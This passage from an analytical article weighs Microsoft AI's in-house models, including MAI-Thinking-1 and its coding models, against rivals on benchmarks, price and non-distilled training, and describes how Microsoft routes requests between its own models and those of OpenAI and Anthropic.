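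On this view, MAI-Thinking-1 should count as the first result of a process that is slower because it doesn't distil a stronger model. Distillation gives good scores quickly, but those scores partly measure the stronger model's ability. Microsoft had to develop its own data, tasks and graders, which it can reuse. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* reported that the company planned further models based on the same data pipeline. If the process works, later models should improve faster than the frontier.

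There is some evidence that this is happening in coding. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 46.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in June, and MAI Code 2 scored 84.6% on version 2.1 in November. The test versions differ, as does the software in which the models ran, so some of the increase may not come from the models themselves. But the increase is large, and it came in the area where the June model was weakest. The gain in pre-training efficiency that Microsoft AI reported for MAI-Base-2 is further evidence of improvement. There is no evidence yet for general reasoning, because Microsoft has released only one general reasoning model trained without an outside teacher.

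Customers judge a model more simply, by its answers and its price, because they don't benefit from how hard it was to build. The commenter on Hacker News judged MAI-Code-1-Flash this way, comparing its 51% with the 49.5% scored by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. The difference is about 11 tasks, which could be due to chance.

The same test applies to Microsoft AI's claim that MAI-Thinking-1 has the best ratio of price to performance in its weight class. Kimi K2.6 is in that class and scores higher, so the claim can be true only if Kimi costs enough more to outweigh the difference in scores. Microsoft AI's catalogue entry doesn't include that comparison.

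A model's history can matter to a buyer if it changes something the buyer will notice. Microsoft AI argues that a model trained without a teacher is easier to steer, and a customer could test this by checking how well MAI-Thinking-1 follows the customer's own instructions. An organization may also prefer Microsoft's description of its training data, within the limits of what it covers. Businesses already using Azure can get a capable model without adding a supplier, as *Microsoft strikes out on its own* argues, but they can also buy OpenAI's models through the same account.

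A purchase should therefore depend on quality, price and any specific legal or contractual need. The promise of better models later is a weak reason to choose this one now, because the standard interface makes it fairly easy to switch when they arrive. The absence of distillation matters more to investors, competitors and others judging Microsoft as an AI laboratory. Microsoft's next general reasoning model will give them much better evidence of its ability than the first.

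### How far Microsoft still relies on its rivals

According to The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella has said that OpenAI and Anthropic models still handle some requests in Microsoft's products. Microsoft sends work to an MAI model when that model matches or beats the alternative, and says it already does so in many cases.

To make this possible, Microsoft keeps a product's memory, skills and background information outside the model. Nadella's standard is that a product should keep improving on its own tests even after engineers remove any one model. This makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, but it also lets a better or cheaper rival replace an MAI model. Customers can use a similar system. LLMReference lists Microsoft's Model Router, which picks a model for each request and can favour cost, quality or a balance of the two.

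Microsoft's mix of in-house and outside models is most visible in programming. The Stack reported in June that Microsoft was making MAI-Code-1-Flash the default in GitHub Copilot, where it needed up to 60% fewer tokens than the Claude models also available there. Excel's Copilot included Claude models too. The two newest MAI coding models are now on general release in GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft still sells OpenAI's latest models on Foundry. Its licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032, so it has no contractual reason to replace those models quickly.

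Microsoft has not published the share of requests that each company's models handle. It probably depends on OpenAI and Anthropic most for difficult general reasoning, since no Microsoft product is known to run on MAI-Thinking-1. In Excel, for example, Microsoft has claimed parity with GPT-5.6 only for the most common tasks, so the harder ones are the most likely to go to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.
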